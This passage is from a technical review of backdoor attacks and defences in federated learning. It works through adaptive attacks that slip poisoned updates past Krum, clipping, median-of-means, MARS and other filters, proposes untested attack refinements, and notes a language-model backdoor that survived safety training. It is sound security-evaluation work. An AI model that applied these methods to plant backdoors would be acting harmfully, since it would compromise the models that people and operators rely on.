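A poisoned update that lies far from the honest ones is easy to recognise as an outlier, so there should be a distance $\delta_1$ above which the filter always removes the backdoor. A poisoned update that lies very close to the honest ones changes the model only slightly, and a little clean training should erase the change. There should therefore also be a distance $\delta_2$ below which the repair always works. To survive both stages, the attacker needs

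$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

If $\delta_1$ is 0.8 and $\delta_2$ is 0.5, an update at distance 0.6 gets through. If the server strengthens the repair until $\delta_2$ is 0.9, no update gets through at any distance. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that a suitable combination can close the gap this way, and in their abstract they go further and promise a defence that, with the right parameters, "must succeed against any attack". They think earlier combinations failed because their parts were too similar. FLAME's filter, clipping and noise left it open to many attackers who each make a small change, and another defence combined two kinds of repair.

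The step from the two thresholds to the conjecture is weak. Some $\delta_2$ must exist, because an update identical to the honest ones contains no backdoor to remove. But the conjecture depends entirely on the sizes of the two thresholds, and the argument doesn't give either.

The thresholds also measure different things. The distance $\delta$ describes a single round, while the server repairs the model once, after the last round. Small shifts in the same direction can add up over many rounds, and the repair has to correct the accumulated shift.

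For some rules, $\delta_1$ doesn't exist. One is *median of means*, which puts the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages for each parameter. Suppose three groups have averages of 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 2. If a malicious client in the first group raises that group's average to 100, the median becomes 3. Raising it to 1,000 also gives 3, so increasing the attacker's distance tenfold doesn't make the defence more effective. Norm clipping has the same property, since it shortens any update longer than the bound to that bound and then includes it.

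A single distance can't measure how well a backdoor resists repair. Repair with clean images hardly changes weights that matter only when the trigger is present, so two backdoors at the same distance may differ considerably in how well they survive it.

A server can always close the gap if accuracy doesn't matter, for instance by discarding the clients' updates and training on its own data. The conjecture is interesting only if the gap can close while the model stays useful, and experiments are needed to test whether it can.

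### Three ways to stay just inside the filter

All the attacks search for the largest step towards the backdoor that the server will still accept, using a method that depends on the server's rule.

Against norm clipping, the attacker scales its update to the bound, without needing to see any other client's update. With eight malicious clients out of 20, this worked at every bound Fenaux and colleagues tried. Tighter bounds only delayed the backdoor, and they reduced accuracy by up to 20%. Against median of means, the attacker makes its updates large enough to dominate their groups, which shifts the median of each parameter slightly in the attacker's favour. One malicious client was too few, but two reached an attack success rate of almost 100%.

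Against rules that select updates, the attacker moves its poisoned update $u_p$ towards the honest average $u_h$:

$$u = \alpha\, u_p + (1-\alpha)\, u_h$$

It then uses *bisection* to search for the largest $\alpha$ that the rule accepts, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range and keeping the half that contains the limit. Ten tests locate the limit to within a thousandth of the starting range. The malicious clients all send the same update, so with eight of them among 20 clients, seven of the ten neighbours in Krum's sum for a malicious update are copies at distance zero.

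The remaining method is to minimise the defence's score by adjusting the update with gradient steps until the update passes. Loss-constrained training did this in 2018 with an estimate of the score, but a full-information adversary can calculate the actual score.

### One bisection by hand

The five-client example shows how the search works against Krum. The honest updates are A = (1, 2), B = (2, 1), C = (2, 2) and D = (3, 2), and their average is (2, 1.75). The poisoned update is (0, 4). Krum selects the update with the lowest score.

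| $\alpha$ | Update sent | Its score | Best honest score | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 2.88) | 2.53 | 1.77 | A |
| 0.25 | (1.5, 2.31) | 0.70 | 1.35 | The attacker |
| 0.375 | (1.25, 2.59) | 1.33 | 1.42 | The attacker |
| 0.4375 | (1.13, 2.73) | 1.86 | 1.55 | A |

After ten tests the attacker reaches $\alpha \approx 0.389$ and sends (1.22, 2.62). The honest scores change from line to line because the malicious update becomes a neighbour of A and C, so the attacker must recalculate every score in each test.

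Knowing the rule matters here because Krum would have rejected the update from the attack by Yang and colleagues. That attack only keeps its update within the largest distance between any two honest updates, and it retained 43% of the same poisoned deviation. Fenaux and colleagues describe Krum's score as a sum of plain distances, whereas Blanchard and colleagues use squared distances. Both versions give the same limit in this example, but an evaluator should check which one a server uses.

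On CIFAR-10, a single malicious client using this kind of interpolation got its update selected in every round, with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The 2025 version of the paper set $\alpha$ by a formula in that experiment and used bisection for non-IID data and for MNIST. The attack also made the model more accurate. Krum normally uses only one client's update, but about half of the malicious update was the average of the honest ones, so it included information from every honest client.

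### What broke, and what the repair saved

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Fenaux and colleagues divided the images evenly at random among 20 clients and tested one, two, four and eight malicious ones. They called a defence broken if the attack success rate exceeded 50%. The smallest number that broke each defence was:

| Rule | Alone | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | Not broken by 8 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 |
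| Median of means | 2 | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 | Not broken by 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | Not broken by 8 |

The numbers are upper limits, because three clients might also have broken Multi-Metrics. With repair, the attack success rates for the three unbroken combinations were 13.7%, 26.9% and 35.5% when eight clients were malicious.

The pattern fits the objection about $\delta_1$. Repair helped Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics, which can all discard a suspicious update. The combinations that failed used clipping or medians, which only limit how far an update moves the result.

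The repair itself is a version of *super-fine-tuning*, in which the learning rate swings between low and high values during the extra training. It was designed for models trained in one place. On a federated CIFAR-10 model it destroyed the accuracy and left the backdoor working, until Fenaux and colleagues limited the length of the gradients. Even then it was no defence by itself, as the 2025 version's results with 2,000 clean images and a small patch as the trigger show. These are the attack success rates after repair:

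| Malicious clients | Repair only | Median of means | Norm clipping | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 4.8% | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 84.7% | 40.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 91.5% | 96.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 90.8% | 84.0% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after repair | 79–82% | 79–82% | 84% | 75–76% |

Before repair, Krum's models had attack success rates of at least 96.9%, so the repair removed most of a fully established backdoor. The repair did the same on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, where success under Krum was also above 96%. Krum with repair also resisted older attacks such as model replacement.

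### How good is "not broken"?

A rate of 35.5% means that more than a third of triggered pictures still get the attacker's label, compared with only about 2% to 4% in models where the backdoor had failed to take hold. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a content filter can try several, and if the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 73% of the time. The 50% threshold is a convention from earlier papers, and an operator might reasonably want a threshold of 5%.

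The averages also cover only three runs. A separate experiment used five runs for each amount of clean data, and the average stayed below 50% for every amount. However, one run with 100 clean images ended at 67.7%, and results with 2,000 images still varied widely. The rise from 11.7% to 36.3% under Krum suggests that a stronger attack might push the result above 50%.

Krum with repair was about eight points less accurate than undefended training, which reached 83% to 85%. Most of this loss comes from Krum, which learns from only one update per round, and the repair lowered accuracy by another one to four points. With only 500 clean images, the repair usually removed backdoors more thoroughly but reduced accuracy much more. Under norm clipping with eight malicious clients, attack success after repair was 20% instead of 84%, and accuracy was 68% instead of 84%.

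The server also needs those clean images. Two thousand images are 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and they came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which a server in a real federation can't assume. The server would also have to set the gradient limit. Fenaux and colleagues used limits between 1 and 10, depending on the rule and the number of images, and needed none for MNIST. A server can check the model's accuracy on clean images but can't measure the success of a trigger it doesn't know, so it can't directly tell whether its limit removed the backdoor.

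My main doubt is whether the attacks count as adaptive against both stages. Fenaux and colleagues argue that they do, because the largest update that passes the filter is also the hardest to repair. But they didn't search for the update that best survives repair, and their own results give a reason to think such a search matters. With eight malicious clients under Krum, a small patch and a faint pattern blended over the whole picture both worked almost every time before repair. After repair, the patch worked 36% of the time and the blended pattern 9%.

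They did try Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning. With eight malicious clients and no filter, its success rate fell from 95.5% to 35.7% after repair. The natural next step is for the attacker to combine the approaches by simulating the repair on its own clean data, choosing the trigger and training method that survive best, and only then using bisection to get past the filter. Eight malicious clients together hold 19,200 images, nearly ten times as many as the server uses.

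### If the attacker has the server's clean data

Fenaux and colleagues don't list the server's clean images as something their adversary knows. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how much keeping such images secret can matter, using their own filter, SURA. The server trains each client's model to do worse on ten clean images, measures how much its error rises after 12 steps, and rejects clients whose models show an unusually large rise.

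The experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, and four of the 20 clients were malicious. An attacker who adapted both the direction and the length of its updates reached an attack success rate of 0.37% without the ten images and 94.91% with the exact images. Adapting only the direction gave 0.73% with the images, so an evaluator who tested only that attack would have concluded that disclosing them was harmless.

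Krum with repair might not collapse in the same way, because 2,000 images are harder to train around than ten, and SURA filters updates instead of repairing the model. Giving the adversary the 2,000 images would test this, and it is a small change to the experiment. A server can legitimately keep its data secret if it can replace the data after a leak, but the claim of robustness should then state that secrecy as a condition.

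### MARS: looking for sensitive neurons

The 2026 version of *Hammer and Anvil* describes attacks on thirteen defences, but Fenaux and colleagues didn't run six of the attacks, so those six are hypotheses. They had already conjectured in 2025 that their approach would defeat MESAS, whose code wasn't available. Another of the untested attacks targets MARS, a defence from Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025).

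Wan and colleagues think filters fail because distances and angles are not necessarily connected to backdoors, so attackers can imitate honest values. They want to measure *backdoor energy*, the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger is added to a picture. The server has neither the pictures nor the trigger, so they derive an upper bound, which is the size of the trigger multiplied by the *Lipschitz constants* of the earlier layers and of the neuron itself. A Lipschitz constant is the most by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If a neuron's constant is 3, a change of 0.1 in its input can change its output by at most 0.3. Within a layer, only the neuron's own constant differs from one neuron to another, and MARS uses that constant alone.

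The server can calculate this from the weights. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the top 5% of values in each layer and joins them into one list per client.
2. It compares the lists by *Wasserstein distance*, which for lists of equal length means sorting both and averaging the differences. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2) are only 0.4 apart, while (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is 2 away from the first and 2.4 from the second.
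3. It divides the clients into two clusters. If the clusters are less than 0.03 apart, it keeps everybody.
4. Otherwise it keeps the cluster with the lower energy, whichever is larger.

Because of the last step, MARS doesn't need an honest majority, and it rejected every malicious model even when 95% of clients were malicious. In the main tests, four of 20 clients in each round were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the 3DFed attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against six other filters, including FLAME and Multi-Krum, but only 9.9% of the time against MARS. A clean model would also score about 9.9%, because Wan and colleagues include pictures that already belong to the target class when they measure attack success.

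Without the trigger and the earlier layers, the simplified formula measures only a neuron's general sensitivity, which may go along with a backdoor but which an attacker can train down like any other statistic. Wan and colleagues tested this by adding the sum of all energies to the attacker's loss, with a weight $\lambda$. Up to $\lambda = 0.01$, MARS rejected every malicious model. At 0.05 and 0.1, the malicious models had less energy than the honest ones, so MARS kept every malicious model and rejected at least 97.5% of the honest ones. Attack success was then 100% and main-task accuracy 10%, which suggests that the model gave every picture the same label.

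Wan and colleagues then changed the last step to keep the larger cluster, and this version stopped the attack at every $\lambda$. But it needs an honest majority, which the original was meant to work without. Neither version has been shown to protect against both this attack and a malicious majority.

The untested values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.05 may matter more than the tested ones. At 0.01 the malicious models still stand out for their high energy, and at 0.05 for their low energy. Somewhere in between, their energies should roughly match honest ones, and the clusters might be close enough for the server to keep all the models. Bisection would be an easy way to search this range. A better attack would penalise the Wasserstein distance to honest lists, because a sum can match while the individual values differ. The attacker can estimate this distance using clean models of its own.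 Choosing the larger cluster would not help against such an attack.

### Doing without the honest updates

Few real attackers can read every honest update, but this hinders attacks on Krum less than one might expect. In *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), the attacker imitates the honest updates by training six clean models on its own data in each round, varying the learning rate and the length of training so that the models differ as honest clients' models would. It trains the backdoor first without any constraint, then with a loss that includes an approximate Krum score calculated from the six imitations. If the resulting update is too far from the imitation with the best score, the attacker pulls it towards that imitation.

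With ten clients per round, three of them malicious, the final attack success rate on CIFAR-10 under Krum was 100%, with 91.8% main-task accuracy. The constrain-and-scale attack of 2018 reached 76% attack success and 71.3% accuracy. With a single malicious client per round, attack success was still 98.2%. The backdoor succeeded even though Krum selected a malicious update in only 29 of 100 rounds. Fenaux and colleagues' adversary, which sees the honest updates, got a malicious update selected in every round, so seeing them still gives an attacker an advantage.

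Subramanian and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. After the attack had taken hold, accuracy fell below 75% in 22 rounds when they trained for the backdoor and the score together from the start, but in only three rounds with the full method. They expect the attack to weaken when clients' data differ strongly, because the imitations are then poor. It still reached 98.2% in their most uneven setting.

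*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) adapts the attack on backdoor-critical layers to hide the traces that FedMAST, the defence it proposes, looks for. The adapted attack still worked against Multi-Krum and partly against FLAME, but FedMAST rejected all the malicious updates and kept attack success below 1%. However, FedMAST also rejected 13.5% of honest updates, disproportionately from a few clients. It rejected 69.2% of the honest updates from five of the data partitions.

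Neither attack targeted a server that repairs the model afterwards. No independent attack on the combined defences appears to have been published by late 2026, so the evidence for them comes from the team that designed them.

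## What a claim of robustness must show: evaluation rules from 2018 to 2026

As with the filter-and-repair defences, designers of defences for collaborative learning usually test their own work. They know it best, but they also have a reason to stop attacking it once it holds up. Researchers on a related problem faced this difficulty earlier, and many of the rules they developed also apply here.

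### Rules from research on adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences against such inputs, all newly accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change the input. Better attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

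Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is searching badly: a crude attack does better than a refined one, an attacker who can't see the model does better than one who can, or loosening the limits on the attacker doesn't make the attack more successful. None of these should happen, because an attacker can always leave extra power or knowledge unused. Bhagoji and colleagues' test of the median shows the first sign, since the simpler attack did better.

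Two of their techniques carry over directly. When part of a defence has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the defence unchanged and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Using the approximation for both steps worked much less well or not at all. An attacker could use this technique on COUNT, the MESAS metric that depends on the signs of changes. When a defence uses random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This requires knowing how the defence draws the numbers, but not the numbers themselves.

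By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their designers. The new attacks used known tools and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Some designers had reused an attack on an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had minimised a loss that did not closely match the attack's goal, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Wan and colleagues' attack on MARS has this second fault, because it lowers the total energy while the server compares whole lists of energies.

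Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the complete defence, look for the one or two components that matter, and add complications only when a simple attack fails. They also conclude that nobody can automate this process. AutoAdapt is at most a partial exception, because it adjusts the penalties automatically but a person must still decide what to constrain.

Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence. A defence should therefore be judged by its worst result across all the attacks tried rather than its average, since an attacker will choose the attack that works best.

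Following this advice takes more computing time in collaborative learning. An attacker can try thousands of altered inputs on a finished model in a short time, but each new attack on training requires hundreds of training rounds. Evaluators are therefore tempted to try few attacks and run each one only a few times.

### What fifty defence papers tested

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, examined how 50 papers had tested their defences against poisoning. Khan and colleagues extended the audit in 2025 and describe six weaknesses. The last column gives an example of each, usually with 20% of clients malicious:

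| Weakness | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only MNIST digits, an easy task | About 30% | An attack on the trimmed mean cost 2 points of accuracy on MNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10 |
| IID data | About 50% | Accuracy under attack was 80% with mildly uneven data and 59% with very uneven data |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | An attack on MNIST cost 15 points over 2,000 slow rounds, but 2 points over 50 rounds of federated averaging |
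| No test with a large fleet of devices | 76% | With under 2% of clients malicious, one attack had no effect even on plain averaging |
| Only simple attacks, such as swapped labels | About 40% | An adaptive attack got past FLDetector |
| Only the global model's overall accuracy | 96% | After an attack on unbalanced data, accuracy was 48% overall but 27% when averaged over the classes |

Most of these weaknesses make a defence look stronger than it is. The slow algorithm instead gives the attacker more rounds to do damage, which makes existing rules look weak and a new defence look necessary.

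Papers that use non-IID data may still make the defence's task too easy. One common method sorts clients into groups and gives each group more of one class, so clients in the same group have similar data. A *Dirichlet* split draws a separate mix of classes for every client. At the most uneven setting of each method, the trimmed mean had 75% accuracy under attack with the grouped split and 59% with the Dirichlet split.

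Besides the trimmed mean, Khan and colleagues re-evaluated two newer defences, one of which was FLDetector. In the adaptive attack on it, malicious clients predict their own next update just as the server does, then add a harmful change whose length equals the average gap between clients' updates and the predicted updates. With federated averaging and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed every malicious client on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, and two thirds of them on CIFAR-10. The FEMNIST result adds little, because FLDetector had already missed every malicious client there without the adaptive attack. Khan and colleagues report only detection rates for this attack, so the results don't show how much damage the undetected clients did.

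The other defence, FedRecover, repairs a poisoned model after the server has identified the malicious clients. It estimates most of the remaining clients' updates from stored ones instead of retraining from the start. It came within about one point of full retraining on MNIST but fell short by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. It did worse when the server misidentified clients. When the server missed half the malicious clients and wrongly excluded half the honest ones, FedRecover raised FEMNIST accuracy from 57% to only 59%, compared with 82% for training on honest clients alone. In one comparison using the same amount of communication, retraining reached about 80% and FedRecover 76%. Khan and colleagues had to write their own version of FedRecover, but it matched the published results on the two easy datasets.

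Their large-scale test has one of the weaknesses they criticise. They trained a language model on posts by about 300,000 Stack Overflow users and concluded that plain averaging is robust when few clients are malicious. But they tested only Fang and colleagues' attack. They did not try a hugely boosted update, which can destroy a plain average in one round.

### The same rule, opposite verdicts

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the set-ups differ and some of the code contains mistakes. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put 14 attacks and 17 defences into one framework and found several errors. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the picture, although a real attacker can change only the original picture. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no picture can have, and the attack became much weaker once the team corrected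 this. Another attack used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

These are some of the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the first and third columns, malicious clients attack whenever the server picks them. In the second, they all attack in a single round with boosted updates. The IBA attack optimises its trigger against the global model.

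| Rule | Fixed trigger, many rounds | Fixed trigger, one boosted round | IBA, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

The last rule in the table reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree. Krum does better than the trimmed mean against the first attack but worse against the second, so an evaluator who ran only one attack would prefer whichever rule did better against it. In its worst result, each rule in the table fails at least 60% of the time.

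Averages over rounds can hide failures in the same way. Under the robust learning rate defence, the fixed trigger worked 11.3% of the time on average but 100% of the time in its peak round, and an operator might deploy the model from that round.

IBA's trigger made the model misclassify up to 60% of images before the attacker had poisoned anything. The trigger works partly as an adversarial example, and filtering updates can't remove that effect. Evaluators should therefore also test the trigger on a model trained without attackers and report its success rate there as the baseline.

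The attacker in Dao and colleagues' experiments doesn't know the server's rule, so the benchmark can show that a defence fails but not that it withstands an adaptive attack. Krum's 5.1% illustrates this limit, since Fenaux and colleagues' full-information adversary got past Krum with a single client.

### When extra attackers look like a better attack

Comparisons between attacks can be unfair too. In a *distributed backdoor attack*, the adversary splits the trigger into pieces and each malicious client trains on one. Several papers have reported that this makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. The original paper compared four clients holding one piece each with a single client holding the whole trigger, but four clients also send more poisoned updates than one, whatever trigger they use.

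Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, made the missing comparison, in which the same number of clients all use the whole trigger. Of their 875 training runs, 20 did not finish. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning.

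They also repeated the kind of experiment that had favoured splitting the trigger, with each attacker sending one boosted update. After 100 rounds of honest training, the split trigger was 8.5 points ahead of the single attacker, in line with the earlier claim. But four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead, and a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them.

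Unequal tuning can be just as misleading. Lian and colleagues first chose the length of the attackers' local training to suit the whole trigger, and on small networks the split trigger trailed by as much as 56.1 points. When each version used its own best setting, the split trigger did slightly better.

Splitting a trigger helps when the pieces lie far apart. In the original CIFAR-10 layout the pieces were close together, and after 100 honest rounds the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, it was 16.6 points ahead. Models trained on pieces also react to a single piece. The best piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of the fifteen papers that Lian and colleagues checked had tested single pieces, so a defence could have removed the whole trigger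 and left a working piece unnoticed. Lian and colleagues did not find this when they tested three repair methods.

The experiments cover only small image patches, with five runs per setting. Exact equality is also impossible because a piece of the trigger has fewer pixels than the whole, so evaluators have to state what they kept equal, including at least the number of malicious clients and the number of poisoned updates.

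### FL-WBC: an argument in place of an attack

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021; not the team that studied norm clipping in 2019) argue in *FL-WBC* that no adaptive attack on their defence can be effective. FL-WBC runs on the honest clients and removes the effects of poisoned updates that the server has accepted. They observed that a poisoned model can stay poisoned for many rounds. They attribute this to flat directions, in which a change to the parameters hardly alters the honest clients' gradients, so honest training does not undo it. Honest clients therefore add random noise to the parameters whose gradients barely change from one training step to the next.

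In the FL-WBC experiments, five of the ten clients in each attacked round were malicious, more than the median or the trimmed mean can be expected to handle. FL-WBC removed the effect of an attack within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, and it reduced accuracy by less than five points. This is useful evidence that the defence works against ordinary attacks, but the model may still be poisoned much of the time. The attackers were active in one round out of ten on average, so if each attack takes five rounds to wear off, the model is poisoned about 41% of the time.

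The argument against adaptive attacks rests on three obstacles: the defence depends on honest clients' private data, the attacker can't predict which clients the server will pick, and the noise is random. These are real obstacles to an attack that needs to know exactly what the defence will do, but an attacker may only need to know what it does on average. Athalye and colleagues used averaging against random defences for this reason. Suppose a backdoor works whenever a certain parameter is above 1, and the honest clients' noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. An attacker who sets the parameter to exactly 1 succeeds half the time, but one who sets it to 2 has a margin of 2.5 standard deviations and succeeds 99% of the time, without predicting any of the noise.

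The appendix to *FL-WBC* contains the beginnings of such an attack. Malicious clients train with an extra loss term that steers the poison into flat directions, and in three of ten attacked rounds the effect lasted longer. Sun, Li and colleagues used this experiment to support their explanation of why poison persists, not to test the defence. An evaluator could run the same attack against FL-WBC and have the attacker simulate noisy honest training on its own data. The defence adds noise in flat directions and honest training counteracts poison in the others, so the attack might well fail, but only an experiment would show whether it does.

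### BoBa: one stage tested

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran an adaptive attack in *BoBa*. Their defence is meant for non-IID data and compares clients only with others that have similar data. The server estimates from each update which classes the client holds, then sorts clients into overlapping clusters so that each client belongs to about the same number. Within a cluster, every client in effect votes for the client whose update is closest in direction to its own. The server weights each client by the exponential of the number of votes it receives.

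Jiang and colleagues assumed that the adaptive attacker could fool the server's estimate by pretending to hold every class, in the hope of entering more clusters. This assumption favours the attacker and tests a plausible weak point. The attack success rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.015% for the ordinary attack, a difference of two or three pictures in 10,000. They also counted how often malicious clients were selected and found no increase, which explains why the attack failed. They acknowledge that other adaptive attacks are possible.

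One of these would target the vote. If honest updates point in unrelated directions, their average is more similar to each of them than they are to one another. An attacker who sends an estimate of that average with a backdoor mixed in might therefore collect most of the votes. Suppose ten clients cast one vote each, and the malicious update gets six, four others get one each and five get none. The malicious client's weight is then

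$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4e + 5} \approx 96\%$$

Honest updates within a cluster may be so similar that the backdoor would stand out and this attack would fail. But the exponential makes the vote an obvious target, and the published test did not attack it.

BoBa kept the success rates of six attacks below 1% on four datasets, but some of these attacks hardly worked without a defence, so its results against them are weak evidence that it works. On MNIST, the distributed backdoor succeeded 2% of the time under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, IBA reached only 10.4%, whereas Dao and colleagues' version reached 100%.

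### Nine requirements

A claim of robustness needs the following:

1. A threat model that states how many clients the adversary controls, what it knows and how often the server picks its clients. Otherwise nobody can tell which attacks would refute the claim.
2. An attack that succeeds when there is no defence. SafeSplit's tail-only test lacked one, so the attack's failure was no evidence for SafeSplit.
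3. An attack on every stage of the defence together. A backdoor that passes a filter easily may not be the one that survives the repair.
4. Attacks tuned to the defence, with a record of the settings tried and of where each attempt failed. Readers can then judge whether the defence was strong or the search was poor.
5. Equal budgets for the attacks and defences under comparison. Otherwise extra clients or extra tuning can pass for a better method.
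6. Non-IID data, with the method of division stated, because differences between honest clients give an attacker room to hide.
7. A period of honest training after the last attack. In Dao and colleagues' tests, the fixed trigger did better under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging while the attack lasted. Afterwards it stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds under the trimmed mean, but for 263 under plain averaging.
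8. Main-task accuracy with and without an attack, also for separate clients and classes. A defence can stop a backdoor simply by learning little, and the cost may fall on a few people.
9. Enough independent runs, with the result of each one.

Many evaluations stop at three runs, which is very few. Training involves chance, and the same attack may plant its backdoor in one run and fail in the next. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, it fails in all of $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of $p$ that the failures leave plausible, a 95% upper bound:

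$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

An attack that fails three times could therefore still work more than half the time. The bound also applies only to the attack that was tested, and more runs cannot rule out a better attack that nobody tried. It also depends on what counts as success. Under the 50% threshold in *Hammer and Anvil*, a run that ends at 49% counts as a failure.

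Averaging over runs can hide the same problem. A mean attack success rate of 20% over five runs may come from one complete success and four complete failures. Lian and colleagues found that split-trigger attacks often behave like this.

### A vote that three clients cannot overturn

Even if a hundred attacks fail, a better one may succeed. A *certificate* proves that no attack within stated limits can change the model's output. Ensemble FL, one of the certified defences in Khan and colleagues' survey, combines the clients' models in many different groups and takes a vote among the resulting models. A simpler version, in which the groups don't overlap, is easy to work out by hand.

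Divide 100 clients into 20 groups of five. Each group trains its own model without contact with the others, and for every new picture each model casts one vote. Suppose three clients are malicious. Each belongs to only one group, so they can corrupt at most three models. The worst that a corrupted model can do is to take its vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Three models can narrow it by six, so a lead of seven is safe. If the honest vote is 13 to 6, with one vote for a third class, the attackers can reduce it to 10 to 9 but can't change the winner. A lead of 12 to 6 could become a tie. In general, with $m$ malicious clients, the prediction is safe if

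$$\text{lead} > 2m$$

By the same reasoning, if the server observes a lead of seven, the winner would have been the same without the attack. The proof doesn't depend on how the attackers train, what they know or whether the data are IID.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only 5% of the clients. Every prediction also requires running 20 models instead of one. Tolerating more attackers takes more groups, which leaves less data for each. With 20 groups, even a unanimous vote withstands only nine malicious clients. Withstanding 20, the usual number in experiments with 100 clients, takes at least 41 groups of two or three clients each. Groups could overlap, but 100 clients can form more than 75 million different groups of five, so a server could train models on only a sample of them.

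The certificate covers at most three malicious clients, so it no longer holds if the attacker registers a fourth. It also applies to one input at a time, so an evaluator should report the share of test inputs on which the vote is both correct and certified. A prediction with a small lead may still be hard to attack, but the proof doesn't cover it. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If a trigger such as IBA's already fools honestly trained models, the wrong answer may win by seven votes and be certified.

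Some defences that their designers call certified don't give this kind of protection. FL-WBC's "certified robustness guarantee" is a lower bound on how far an attack's effect on the parameters moves from its original value, provided that no further attack occurs. It doesn't cover predictions. A large distance doesn't prove that the effect is shrinking either, since an effect that starts at 1 moves equally far whether it falls to 0 or grows to 2.

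### From pictures to language models

Khan and colleagues found that the papers in their survey relied on image classification, but results on images can be a poor guide to text. In Jiang and colleagues' tests without a defence, the distributed backdoor succeeded 17.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 96.5% in a model that classified tweets by sentiment. FLTrust cut a basic backdoor's success rate from 96% to 31% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 6% on the tweets. In 2020, by contrast, norm clipping had worked better on CIFAR-10 than on Reddit comments.

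The text models in such tests are also small. Dao and colleagues chose models with fewer than 20 million parameters because phones have limited resources. Even Llama-3.2 1B has more than fifty times as many.

Fine-tuning a large language model also changes what participants send. They often train only an *adapter*, a small addition to the network made of pairs of matrices that the model multiplies together. Different pairs can have the same product and so change the model identically. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, (1, 6) and (2, 3) would both give 6, although they are 3.2 apart. A server that compares adapters by distance may therefore measure differences that have no effect on the model. An evaluator has to find out whether the server measures the matrices or their product, and design the attack accordingly.

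Measuring success is also harder with text, because someone has to judge whether a paragraph does what the attacker wanted, whereas an image classifier either gives the attacker's label or doesn't. A trigger can be a phrase with many possible wordings, and Lian and colleagues list triggers split into pieces of text as an open problem.

Decentralised reinforcement learning can depart even further from federated averaging. In some setups, participants exchange written answers to training questions and each trains its own copy of the model on them, which leaves a server no updates to clip or compare. A defence has to judge the answers or check that the agreed model produced them, so results for Krum or the median have little bearing on it.

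Persistence matters especially for language models, because developers usually train them further before release. Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline backdoor survived safety training only when the attacker had added it in small steps, so an evaluator who added it all at once would have concluded that safety training was enough to remove it.
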